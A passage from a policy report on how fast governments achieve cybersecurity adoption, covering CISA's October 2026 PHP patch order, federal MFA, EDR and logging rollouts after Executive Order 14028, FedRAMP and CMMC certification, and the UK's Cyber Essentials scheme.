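In October 2026 agencies faced a three-day order on a much larger scale. PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites, had two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. On 21 October CISA urged everyone to update, though it had not yet seen any attacks (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). It added the flaws to the KEV catalog on the evening of 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October to fix them. CISA advised organisations to take systems offline if they couldn't update them immediately.

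Researchers at the AI company Perplexity had just recorded what appears to be the first successful attack, on decoy servers they had set up to attract intruders (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). CISA's rules count attempted attacks as exploitation, so it did not need to wait for a successful one, but five days still passed between its advice and its order.

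CISA does not appear to have published how many agencies met the Thursday deadline. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that it was unclear even how many federal systems use PHP. The nearest measurement comes from Censys, a company that scans the whole internet. It counted 42 million PHP services and found that more than 10 million had received the patch since 21 October. Roughly a quarter were therefore patched in under a week, nearly all by organisations that no directive covers. This shows how fast people can act when they are frightened, but not how much the order added. Some of the remaining services may never be patched, because millions of sites run versions of PHP so old that their owners probably can't update them.

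BOD 26-04's table could have saved those five days if it had been in force. It sets a three-day deadline for a flaw that is internet-facing, automatable and gives total control, even when the flaw isn't in the catalog. Counting from 21 October, agencies would have had until 24 October, two days before the listing. But CISA would have had to judge quickly that attackers could automate the attack, which was hard to be sure of because researchers only found working methods by about 25 October.

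## Running a government-wide rollout: MFA, EDR and logging after Executive Order 14028

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five days after ransomware hit the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and a few months after the discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion. The order required federal civilian agencies to adopt MFA and EDR and to improve their event logging. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memos setting tasks and deadlines for most of this work. OMB reviews agencies' budget requests, which gives it leverage that CISA lacks.

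The order allows a useful comparison because the same agencies received instructions on all three controls from the same authority within a few months. If they adopted one control quickly and another slowly, weak authority can't fully explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the controls also differed in funding, outside help and how OMB defined success.

| Requirement | Deadline | Reached by then | Latest figure |
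|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | November 2021 | Unclear, but only 13 agencies had finished six months later | Replaced by the stricter goal below |
| Phishing-resistant MFA for staff | 30 September 2024 | Unclear | Use up by at least 20% at ten large agencies (late 2023) |
| EDR on 80% of devices | 30 September 2023 | 76 agencies, about three-quarters | 92% of devices on average at large agencies (late 2023) |
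| Top tier of event logging | 27 August 2023 | 3 of 23 large agencies | 19 of the 23 still hadn't shown that they complied (May 2026) |

The large agencies here are the 23 civilian ones named in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, such as the Treasury and NASA. The other 80 or so agencies are smaller.

### MFA

The order gave agencies 180 days to adopt MFA. Congress had already required it by law after a 2015 breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the government's staff records. Clarke (2022), opening a House hearing on the order's first year, said that some agencies had never complied with that law and that attention had drifted once news coverage faded.

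According to official figures, most agency administrators and other privileged network users were already covered by strong login before the order. OMB included this measure in its annual reports to Congress under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report to Congress* (2022) put it at 94% for fiscal year 2021, which ended that September. It had been 93% in 2017 and never rose above 96% in between, which looks very much like an adoption ceiling. Only 62 of 96 agencies had reached the target of 100%.

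At the May 2022 hearing, members of Congress complained that just 13 agencies had fully deployed MFA, according to PubKGroup's *CISO and CISA Report to Congress on Cyber EO Progress*. This figure and the 94% can both be right, because the 94% was an average weighted by number of users and covered only privileged access to networks, while the 13 agencies had deployed MFA everywhere. An old payroll application that accepts only a password would keep an agency out of the 13 without affecting the 94%.

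Old applications were a large part of the problem. In CyberScoop's *Multifactor authentication could be long haul for some federal agencies*, Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, said agencies were giving MFA extraordinary attention but that those with older technology would need time. Turning on MFA in a modern email service means changing a setting and helping staff to enrol. An application written before MFA was common may need new code or a new login system in front of it, and someone has to find each of these applications and pay for the work.

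In January 2022, before most agencies had finished, OMB's memo M-22-09 raised the target to phishing-resistant MFA for staff by the end of September 2024. Public websites that supported MFA had to offer a phishing-resistant option too. Yubico, which sells security keys, notes that the memo also required agencies to stop accepting text messages, phone calls, one-time codes and prompts on a phone. An agency that had rushed to meet the 2021 deadline with phone codes therefore had to redo some of the work. Requiring phishing-resistant MFA from the start would have avoided this, but it would probably have made the first deadline even harder to meet.

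MFA had no large fund of its own, but agencies could apply to the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for government IT projects and to which Congress had added $1 billion in March 2021. OMB also set up a group where agencies could share experience with login technology. By September 2023, CISA's monitoring programme, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), had extended its identity-management tools to 16 large agencies and three small ones.

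OMB changed its measures for fiscal 2022 to count phishing-resistant MFA separately from weaker kinds. This was a clear improvement, but it means the figures from before and after the order can't be joined into one trend. The best later figure comes from the National Cyber Director's 2024 report, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces. By the end of 2023, ten large agencies had increased their use of phishing-resistant MFA on their systems by at least 20%. That figure doesn't show the level they reached, so an agency could have gone from 10% to 30% or from 75% to 95%. CISA's later order on cloud settings suggests that gaps remained, because MFA was among the settings that some agencies still lacked.

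### EDR

EDR had funding before the order was issued. In March 2021, Congress gave CISA $650 million for cybersecurity, and CISA set aside $257 million of it for CDM and EDR, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023). CISA could buy licences in bulk and send contractors to install the software. Under OMB's rules for CDM tools, CISA paid the purchase price and the first year's running costs. Large agencies then had to cover their own costs, while the programme kept paying for some smaller agencies' licences.

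OMB issued its EDR memo, M-22-01, in October 2021. It first gave agencies modest tasks, such as finding gaps in their coverage and talking to CISA about how to fill them, and all 23 large agencies did both. CISA had 180 days, until early April 2022, to write a guide to good deployment, but didn't publish it until December 2022. OMB set a numerical target only that month, when it told agencies to have EDR on at least 80% of government-issued equipment by the end of September 2023.

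EDR deployment started behind schedule and then sped up. In May 2022, CISA was installing EDR at 26 agencies and expected to reach 53 by the end of September, Cybersecurity Dive reported. At the end of September, it was actively deploying at just over 30. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2022* (2023) counted 48 agencies that either used CISA's EDR or said they had covered more than 80% of their known devices. A year later, 76 agencies had reached 80%, 36 with CISA's help and 40 without it, according to OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024).

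The rise from 48 to 76 probably understates the progress, because the earlier count included agencies that had CISA's software on only some of their devices. At the May 2022 hearing, the number of agencies with EDR was 15. If there were 102 agencies and all of them would eventually adopt EDR, going from 15 to 76 in about 16 months implies a logistic curve with a k of about 2.1 and a rise from 10% to 90% in about two years. The same calculation for two-factor authentication at UK businesses gave 15 years. The estimate is rough, because these are different controls in different kinds of organisation and the definition of "having EDR" changed between the two dates, but the gap is too wide for the definitions alone to explain.

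Large agencies were further behind. In August 2023, a month before the deadline, 16 of the 23 reported 80% coverage. Their average coverage reached 92% by the end of the year.

By September 2023 CISA had bought 1.2 million licences but deployed only a little over 750,000. Counting purchases as adoption would have made the rollout look much further along than it was.

M-22-01 also told agencies to give CISA access to their EDR, so its analysts could look for the same intruder across the whole government. This part went much worse. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) found that by March 2025 CISA had fully connected only five of the 23 large agencies and partly connected another five. CISA told GAO it had no authority to make an agency connect. Agencies were understandably keener to install EDR than to connect it to CISA, because installing it helps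 the agency itself, while connecting it mostly helps everyone else and lets an outsider look into the agency's machines.

### Event logging

OMB's logging memo, M-21-31, dates from August 2021. It sorted logs by how useful they are for detecting attacks and gave agencies two years to collect all of them, in the right formats and for the required time. GAO compared the large agencies with this timetable in August 2023:

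| Tier | What an agency must have | Due | Large agencies at this tier, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Some of the most important logs missing | – | 17 |
| 1, basic | All of the most important logs | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | Those of middling importance too | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | All required logs | August 2023 | 3 |

Seventeen agencies had therefore missed even the first deadline by a full year. Seven agencies expected to reach the top tier between fiscal 2024 and 2026, and ten gave GAO no date.

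The three that succeeded were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration attributed their success to projects that had begun before the memo. Agriculture, for example, had already been merging its security operations centres under a 2018 policy. The National Science Foundation credited a better licence and close work with the supplier of its log-analysis system. Two years was enough for some agencies with a head start, but that is little guide to how long an agency starting from scratch would need.

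Storage was one reason the others struggled. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year. An official there told GAO that compliance would mean collecting 70 terabytes a day. The agency would then have to store about 25,600 terabytes instead of 2,600, and pay for that storage every year. Seventeen agencies said they needed more storage, 12 cited missing technology or complicated and outdated systems, and eight cited a lack of staff. One agency thought it would have to triple the team that stores and analyses logs, and another estimated that compliance would take more than nine years unless it got money for contractors.

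Agencies had no fund for logging comparable to the one for EDR. OMB helped them with budgeting and CISA ran workshops, but the memo's deadlines did not fit the budget cycle. Agencies draw up a budget more than a year before it takes effect, so the first regular budget they could still shape after the memo was issued in late August 2021 was probably the one for fiscal 2023, which began on 1 October 2022. The first tier had been due five weeks earlier. CISA did not publish its guidance on carrying out the memo until December 2022.

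### Why EDR went faster

The simplest explanation is that CISA bought EDR for agencies that needed it, while agencies had to find most of the money for logging themselves. The difficulty of the work probably mattered too. EDR is one product that an agency installs in much the same way on thousands of similar computers. Logging involves every firewall, database, cloud service and old application, many of which record events in their own format or barely record them. MFA is in between, because it is easy to add to modern systems but slow to add to older ones.

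We can't tell from the order how much each of these causes contributed, because the easier control also got the money. Forty agencies reached 80% EDR coverage without CISA's help, which suggests that some agencies didn't need central purchasing. But those agencies were probably richer or had started earlier, so we can't infer from them how the other 36 would have done without help.

OMB's scoring also exaggerated the difference. An agency passed the EDR test if it protected 80% of its devices, but it failed the logging test if a single system fell short. An official at one agency told GAO that it had completed 98% of the tier 1 requirements and was still at tier 0. That agency would have passed easily if OMB had asked for 80% of the most important logs, and far fewer than 76 agencies would have met the EDR deadline if OMB had asked for EDR on every device.

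Counting only the agencies that have met every requirement makes sense if attackers will find the one system left unprotected, and it gives officials a reason to finish the difficult cases. But this count doesn't show which agencies need help. Publishing each agency's share of completed requirements as well would show that, and it would take almost no extra work, since an agency has to know that share to tell whether it has finished.

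### What the percentages count

The same rollout can look very different depending on whether progress is measured as a percentage of accounts, systems or agencies. If an agency has phishing-resistant MFA on nine small systems but not on the one system all its staff use, it can report 90% of systems covered while most of its logins remain open to phishing. The percentage of accounts covered would reveal this gap, but it wouldn't show which accounts lack MFA. If 98% of accounts have MFA and the other 2% belong to administrators, an intruder who steals one administrator's password could still take control of a great deal.

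The 92% average for EDR could be misleading in a similar way if it gives every agency equal weight. If one agency has EDR on all of its 10,000 devices and another has it on 60% of its 300,000, the average of their coverage rates is 80%, but only 61% of their combined devices have EDR.

The EDR target also applied only to "known endpoints", so the scores depended on accurate inventories. In GAO's 2025 review of CDM, officials at 16 of the 23 large agencies reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as the same device appearing twice. Double counting can raise or lower measured coverage, depending on whether the duplicated devices have EDR. Seven agencies had to correct CDM data by hand for their FISMA reports, and three of them said they had to do so every time. GAO had earlier put CDM's expected cost at about $10 billion through 2031.

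Inspectors general have rated agencies' security less favourably than OMB has. For fiscal 2023 OMB scored each large agency out of 100, based mainly on data from the agencies themselves. The average was 87, and 12 agencies scored above 90. Inspectors general rated the security programmes of only eight large agencies effective that year. They were judging whole programmes, including planning and training, so both results can be right. But some audit findings bear directly on the reported MFA and EDR percentages. HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance* reports that the department's programme was "Not Effective" in fiscal 2025 for the sixth year running. The auditors told the department to fix its inventories of hardware and software and to enforce its rules on privileged users' access. Without accurate inventories, nobody can be sure of the department's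 EDR coverage, and if the access rules aren't enforced, MFA may be protecting accounts that shouldn't exist.

Progress on these controls can vary widely within one agency, as it did at OPM, whose breach had prompted the 2015 law on MFA. OPM OIG (2025) found that ordinary users had strong MFA and that public-facing systems consistently supported phishing-resistant MFA. OPM also had policies for EDR and logging, but it was not feeding its logs into the system its security staff would use to investigate an intrusion.

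### What was left by 2026

The MFA and EDR requirements outlasted the administration that wrote them. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, built on M-22-09, and GAO was still judging CISA against both that memo and M-22-01 in June 2025. Access to agencies' EDR had changed little. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish offering connections to the remaining large agencies by the end of January 2026, but in May GAO listed its recommendation on this as open, along with the other three from its review of CDM.

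OMB has withdrawn other policies that it issued under the order. In January 2026, it rescinded the memos that made agencies collect security attestations from software suppliers, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). On 22 May, it also rescinded the logging memo. By then, GAO had been asking 19 large agencies to comply with that memo for two and a half years. None had given GAO enough evidence of full compliance, though some may have come close.

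The replacement, M-26-14, requires less data and more judgement from agencies. OMB acknowledged that the old memo had improved agencies' capabilities but wanted to cut the volume and cost of the data they collect, FedScoop reported. Each agency must now send OMB and CISA a plan for using logs both to watch events as they happen and to hunt for intruders and investigate what they did, according to Federal News Network. Logs must stay searchable for six months and retrievable for 12, and the rules also cover systems that contractors run for an agency, according to PubKGroup.

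Letting agencies set logging priorities by risk is a sensible response to an agency facing a tenfold increase in storage, provided that agencies choose the right logs. A patient intruder may go unnoticed for more than a year, and by then the records of the first break-in could be gone. Setting priorities by risk also makes agencies harder to compare, because two agencies could both comply while recording quite different things.

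M-26-14 still grades agencies, now on five levels, and much will depend on whether one unfinished system can again keep a whole agency at the lowest level. GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14* explains that the deadlines run from the day CISA publishes a technical blueprint for logging, which the company expected by late August 2026. Agencies therefore won't miss a deadline while waiting for instructions, as they did in 2022. But every month CISA spends on the blueprint delays adoption by a month.

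## Certification before sale to the US government: FedRAMP and CMMC

An order such as BOD 26-04 binds federal agencies but not the companies that sell to them. A government can set security requirements for those companies through a certification gate, a rule that only suppliers with a given security certificate or authorisation may win a contract. The United States has built two large certification gates. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that agencies use. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to cover defence contractors, but the Pentagon suspended its main requirement in July 2026, four months before it was due to start.

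| Part of the gate | FedRAMP | CMMC Level 2, as designed |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's demand | Certification for cloud services that agencies use | A certificate before winning work that involves sensitive information |
| Standard | Federal security controls from NIST, the US standards institute | NIST 800-171, a shorter list for contractors |
| Assessor | A private firm, paid by the provider | A private firm, paid by the contractor |
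| Authorisation | FedRAMP certifies the service and each agency approves its own use | The assessment firm issues the certificate |
| Duty to keep it | Regular reports on flaws and fixes | A yearly affirmation, and a new assessment every three years |

### One provider's route through FedRAMP

A company that wants to sell software to federal agencies through FedRAMP's traditional route, known as Rev5, first has to find an agency willing to sponsor it. It then writes a plan explaining how it meets each of several hundred security controls and pays an independent assessor to test them. If the agency accepts the results, it approves the software for its own use and sends the file to FedRAMP, whose staff review it so that other agencies can rely on the same work. After that, the company scans its systems for flaws every month and reports the results.

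All this took over a year on average in 2024, according to an estimate by the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, reported in Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). By mid-2024, FedRAMP had authorised fewer than 350 services in a decade (FedRAMP, 2025). More than 75 others with an agency's approval were waiting for its review.

Official figures on cost are harder to find. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed collecting data on assessment costs, but it shelved the proposal a month later. The assessor's fee is only part of the cost, because the company also pays the people who write its security plan and the engineers who fix the problems the assessor finds.

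GSA announced a second route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. FedRAMP (2026) divides it into classes. The inspection company could enter at Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report, a common type of commercial audit report. Once it had a federal customer, it would have 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher. Class B is an updated version of FedRAMP's old "Low" level, and Class C replaces "Moderate".

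20x mainly automates the collection of evidence. FedRAMP sets security outcomes called Key Security Indicators, and the provider writes checks that test its running service against them. For example, a script could read the login settings every day and report a failure if any administrator can get in without phishing-resistant MFA. The provider submits the results in a machine-readable format. People still judge whether the checks test the right things. In its review of the Moderate pilot, FedRAMP (2026) found that approvals went faster when assessors had examined the code behind the checks and when providers had clearly defined what counted as a failure. Assessors were unsure how deeply they should test.

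### What automation did to times and numbers

GSA estimated in August 2025 that authorisation took about five weeks, down from more than a year. The two figures may not be comparable, because the five weeks may leave out the months a provider spends preparing. By then, FedRAMP had also tried 20x only at the Low level. It announced the first Moderate pilot participants on 10 December 2025 and authorised them on 6 March 2026, about 12 weeks later. This was still quick, but the participants had a head start, because the pilot was open only to certain providers, including those that had already passed the Low pilot.

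The number of authorisations also rose sharply, though little of the rise so far is due to automation. FedRAMP's *Timeline* records 144 authorisations in fiscal 2025, up from an average of under 50 a year in earlier years, and the end of the backlog in the same year. Only about a dozen of the 144 came from the first 20x pilot. Most of the others must have come through the traditional route, and many were probably services from the backlog.

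In early November 2026, the programme's public marketplace listed 557 certified services, and FedRAMP counted 37 of them, or about 7%, under 20x. Some of the 37 held only pilot certificates. FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification on 2 November, more than 19 months after GSA announced 20x. A faster certification process can therefore take a long time to build, even for an agency that already runs the old one.

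The numbers should shift soon because the old route is closing. FedScoop reported that it will remain available until 11 June 2027, and on 1 December 2026 FedRAMP announced plans to close out the remaining Rev5 certifications. About 520 services still have to move. This will test 20x much better than the pilots did, because it will show whether reviewers can handle that many services.

### How a gate carries a new rule outward

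Six days after CISA issued BOD 26-04 in June 2026, FedRAMP told every certified cloud provider to adopt matching rules for finding and fixing flaws by 7 December, the same deadline agencies face. FedRAMP had planned to make these rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. The grace period now ends on 7 March 2027, and FedRAMP says it will then revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

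The rules are stricter than CISA's order in one respect, because providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise. This will put more flaws under the shortest deadlines. The rules are also more flexible, because a provider can sometimes block the route to a flaw instead of fixing it at once.

FedRAMP could move this fast because it had already done most of the work. It had published a draft in 2025 and tried the rules out with Rev5 providers from February to May 2026. It could also revoke providers' certificates. In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) tested whether providers answered urgent emails. It received replies from 652 cloud services and put ten that failed the test into remediation, pending revocation. FedRAMP can easily revoke the certificate of a small provider that ignores its email, but it would find this much harder with a service that dozens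 of agencies use every day, and providers of that size probably know it.

The new rules may not protect the same companies' private customers. Many services on the marketplace have names such as "Trimble for Government" or "Replit for Government", which suggests that the provider runs a separate edition for agencies. Private customers benefit if the provider patches both editions together, but they may not if the government edition has its own staff and patching schedule.

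### Whether agencies watch their providers

Certified providers must keep sending security reports, but the reports do little good if agencies don't read them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies: the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, and the Small Business Administration.

| What the agency should do | Systems where it fully did so |
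|---|---|
| Monitor the system's security continuously | 3 of 8 |
| Have procedures for responding to incidents | 3 of 8 |
| Have a service agreement with measurable, enforceable terms | 5 of 8 |

Only three systems passed on all counts: both of Transportation's and one of State's. For its other system, State couldn't show that it had reviewed the provider's reports. Veterans Affairs had no evidence that it collected or reviewed activity logs for either system. When the auditors asked for one of its service agreements, it pointed them to websites with general terms.

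Eight systems are too few to represent the whole government. GAO also judged agencies by their documents, so an agency that did the work without recording it would fail, and a careless but well-documented review might pass. But the weak agreements fit a wider pattern. In 2024, GAO found that 17 of 24 large agencies had no guidance requiring a plan to correct a cloud provider's failure to meet its agreement. Without such terms, an agency's main sanction is to stop using the service, which may also stop the agency's own work.

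### CMMC and the duty it was meant to check

CMMC was designed to verify that defence contractors comply with a duty they already had. A standard contract clause has long required contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, such as sensitive technical drawings, to meet NIST 800-171. The standard has 110 requirements, which assessors break down into 320 points to check.

For years, contractors assessed themselves. According to The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits CMMC's assessors, the Pentagon realised that some were ignoring the clause or misreporting how much of the standard they met. It therefore designed CMMC as a certification requirement with three levels. Level 1 covers basic contract information and relies on self-assessment. Level 2 covers more sensitive information and usually requires an outside assessor. At Level 3, the government carries out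 the assessment.

| Step | Date | Time since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon announces CMMC | Early 2020 | – |
| Programme rule becomes final | October 2024 | More than 4½ years |
| Phase 1, mainly self-assessment | November 2025 | Nearly 6 years |
| Phase 2, outside assessment for Level 2 | November 2026 (suspended) | Nearly 7 years |
| End of the planned phase-in | End of 2028 | Nearly 9 years |

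On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 before it began and set up a task force to review the whole programme (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). In a companion memo, it told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from new solicitations and, at the next opportunity, from existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Contractors must still meet NIST 800-171, but the Pentagon now checks compliance through self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections.

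Most of CMMC's delay came before any contractor faced a deadline. The Cyber AB complains of a three-year pause while officials wrote the rules. Phase 1 then required mainly self-assessments, so nearly six years of work produced a requirement similar to the one it was supposed to replace. By contrast, FedRAMP's new patching rules will take effect six months after CISA's order. But FedRAMP had an easier task, because it was adding a rule to an existing certification program that covers several hundred services, while the Pentagon had to create a profession of assessors and apply certification to tens of thousands of firms.

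About 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates by August 2026, before Phase 2 was due to require them. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, already had certification or were still working towards it after the suspension. Firms that answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on certification than most. The suspension has so far spared slower contractors the cost of an assessment that rivals who prepared early have already paid for, so the Pentagon may find it harder to get anyone to act on its next deadline.

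Redspin argues that CMMC is paused, not repealed, because the regulation behind it still stands and withdrawing it would take a formal process. The Pentagon has set no end date for the pause. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as saying that more than half of the over 1,100 responses to its request for comments favoured the pause and some reform. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

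### Too few assessors

Davies said there were not enough assessors to do all the evaluations needed by November. An estimated 76,598 organisations would need Level 2 under the final rule, according to *CMMC Level 2 Assessment Bottleneck* (2026), a post by Infonaligy, which sells help with compliance. The 2,000 certified by August were about 2.6% of these. Even at 250 new certificates a month, certifying the rest would take about 25 years.

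The Cyber AB counted just over 1,100 certified assessors, and the rules require at least three on each assessment, so there are enough for about 367 teams. Since a certificate lasts three years, keeping all 76,598 organisations certified would take about 25,500 assessments a year. Each team would have to complete 70 a year, or about one every five days, including weekends and holidays. Cutting the minimum team to two, as The Cyber AB suggests, would allow 550 teams, each completing 46 assessments a year.

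CMMC would not have needed that capacity at once, because the requirement was to apply to contractors gradually, as they competed for new work. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. It wants to drop the government background investigation of each assessor, which takes several months. FedRAMP doesn't require one for its assessors at the Low and Moderate levels. Before setting the date for a certification requirement, its designers should probably work out how many assessments each assessor would have to do, since a shortage of assessors gives opponents a good reason to ask for a delay.

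### The precedent of "C2 by '92"

The US government had tried something similar in the 1980s, when the Defense Department's "Orange Book" graded computer systems by their security features. Grade C2 required individual logins, control over who could open which files, and a record of what users did. A 1987 national policy called for this level of protection on most shared government systems by 1992, a goal known as "C2 by '92". Government evaluators tested the products, but so slowly that a product could be out of date by the time it passed, and agencies kept buying unevaluated ones. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 didn't receive its C2 rating until 1995, and the rating covered only a computer that wasn't connected to a network. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, later replaced the Orange Book and moved testing to private laboratories. That added capacity, but Anderson warned that a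 vendor that pays for its own evaluation will look for the most lenient laboratory. FedRAMP and CMMC have the same weakness, because suppliers choose and pay their assessors under both programs.

### Fewer suppliers and slower updates

Requiring certification before sale favours large suppliers because much of the cost is fixed. If certification costs $500,000, a company with $1 million a year in federal sales would spend 50% of a year's sales on it, while one with $500 million would spend 0.1%. The traditional FedRAMP route made this worse for newcomers by requiring an agency sponsor, because agencies were more willing to work with companies that were already certified. Class A under 20x should help because a company can enter before it has a federal customer.

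The Pentagon said it suspended Phase 2 mainly because of the burden on small firms. Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration, said that CMMC affected more than 100,000 small businesses and that costs could approach $600,000, according to GovConWire's *DoW CMMC Phase II Cyber Requirements Suspension* (2026). The Cyber AB replied that about 80% of its assessment firms are small businesses and have passed an equivalent assessment. This is weak evidence that a small machine shop could do the same, because the assessment firms are security specialists. The Cyber AB also has an interest in defending CMMC, since it depends on the program for its existence.

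Its stronger argument is that the largest cost is meeting NIST 800-171, which contractors must still do. The suspension therefore saves compliant contractors only the cost of being assessed, and the biggest savings go to contractors that were not meeting the standard and would have had to start. So if the $600,000 includes the cost of meeting the standard, much of it is what some suppliers would have to spend to do what they had already agreed to do. The expense is still a burden, and some useful suppliers may well leave the market. The Cyber AB suggests tax credits, grants or a secure system run by the government or a large contractor, where small firms could handle the sensitive files without securing their own networks to the same standard.

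Some of the burden comes from unclear scope. Contractors told the Pentagon that its officials label sensitive information inconsistently, so a firm can struggle to tell which of its systems the standard covers. CMMC also leaves out an important risk. Davies complained that it has nothing on protecting the machines on a manufacturing line, even though a contractor needs them to deliver. A factory could pass the assessment and still lose weeks of production to an attack.

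Re-approval can also delay security improvements. A contractor that makes a significant change to a certified network must pay for another full assessment, even if the change makes the network safer. A firm planning to replace its login system might therefore wait until its three-year certificate is due for renewal. The Cyber AB calls this an "acute disincentive" and proposes assessing only what has changed.

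FedRAMP had a similar problem, because providers on the traditional route needed approval before making significant changes. Under 20x, FedRAMP has moved towards having them notify customers instead. Automated checks can show soon after an update whether the service still meets the standard. The Pentagon also wants to replace one-off assessments with continuous checks. That will be harder for a contractor with a few office computers and old factory equipment than for a cloud company whose whole product is software. Many small firms would therefore probably need to hire someone to run the checks.

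## A low-cost certificate for ordinary suppliers: UK Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, is much less demanding for suppliers than CMMC. It requires five basic controls, and firms can assess themselves for a few hundred pounds. Certifiers issued 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, but these cover only about 3% of British businesses with employees.

The five controls came out of investigations by CESG, the forerunner of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), into break-ins at several large organisations. CESG found that capable attackers had used ordinary techniques. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a 2024 NCSC blog post by Anne W, says that one or more of the five controls would have stopped these attacks.

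### Applying for a certificate

| Control | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | Expose only necessary services to the internet |
| Secure configuration | Set up devices to reduce weaknesses and run only what they need |
| User access control | Give accounts only to authorised people, with only the access their jobs require |
| Malware protection | Stop known malware and untrusted software from running |
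| Security update management | Install fixes for known flaws, within 14 days if the flaw is serious |

To apply, a ten-person payroll company would fill in an online questionnaire, have a director sign the answers, and pay between £300 and £500 plus tax. One of more than 400 certification bodies would then check the answers, without testing the company's computers, and decide whether to award the certificate, which lasts 12 months.

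The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, requires the same five controls but adds testing. An assessor examines a random sample of the company's devices and checks whether they withstand basic hacking and phishing attacks. The price depends on the size and complexity of the network. About a third of certificate holders go on to Plus.

A company can choose to certify only part of its business, so a customer needs to read the scope on the certificate. The company can't leave out cloud services that hold its data.

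### Stricter marking for MFA and patching

Until April 2026, a firm could fall short on MFA or prompt patching and still pass if the rest of its answers were good enough. *Important Update* (2026), from IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC, announced that either shortcoming would mean automatic failure. Applicants must now turn on MFA for every cloud service that offers it, even if the service charges extra, and install fixes for high-risk and critical flaws within 14 days of release.

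IASME published the MFA change in November 2025. It applies to applications opened after 26 April 2026, and firms that had already opened one got six months to finish under the old rules. Certificates last one year, so the last ones issued under those rules should expire by about late October 2027, almost two years after the announcement. With a three-year certificate, as in CMMC, some firms could have stayed under the old rules until 2029.

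IASME also tightened Cyber Essentials Plus after its audits found that a small number of firms had failed the patching test and then updated only the devices in the assessor's sample. A firm that fails now has to pass a retest on both the original devices and a new random sample. If 30% of its devices still lack an update, a new sample of ten will miss all of them only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). A firm that fails the retest also loses its basic certificate.

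### The government contract rule

Since 2014, the UK government has required basic security controls from suppliers on certain contracts. The current version, *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025), covers central departments, their agencies and the National Health Service (NHS). It applies when a supplier handles personal information about citizens or officials, provides systems for routine government data, or deals with information about the government's daily business.

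A company that helps unemployed people write CVs would probably need a certificate, as would one that hires out cars to civil servants. A self-employed driving instructor who teaches ten people and holds very little data about them would not. Suppliers must provide either a certificate or equivalent evidence before the buyer awards the contract. Buyers must not demand certification on every contract, because that could drive small firms and charities away.

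The rule has changed little. A 2023 version replaced the original and gave public bodies until 19 December that year to apply it, according to the law firm Blake Morgan. The 2025 update mostly changed the wording to match a new procurement law.

Some buyers have gone further on their own. The Ministry of Defence has asked all its industry partners to obtain a basic defence certificate that requires Cyber Essentials by 31 December 2026, according to Defence Digital's *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026). The 2025 rule did not make certification compulsory for suppliers on G-Cloud, the framework through which public bodies buy cloud services. The newest version of G-Cloud does, according to *G-Cloud 15 Suppliers Take Note*, a blog post by the security vendor Cybertec Security.

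### Twelve years of uptake

In early 2024, almost ten years after the launch, just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate. That was under 1% of the more than 5 million that were eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Most of those 5 million are people working for themselves, so businesses with employees are a fairer base. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), a security company's analysis of official data, uses that base:

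| Size of business | Certified, year to June 2024 | Certified, year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large (250 or more employees) | 40% | 52% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 18% | 24% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Micro (under 10) | 1.0% | 1.4% |

These shares are probably a little high, because the count includes certificates held by charities and public bodies, and one organisation can hold several. The government's headline total of 61,430 is more misleading. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the total combines 46,245 basic certificates with 15,185 Plus certificates, although every Plus holder also has a basic certificate.

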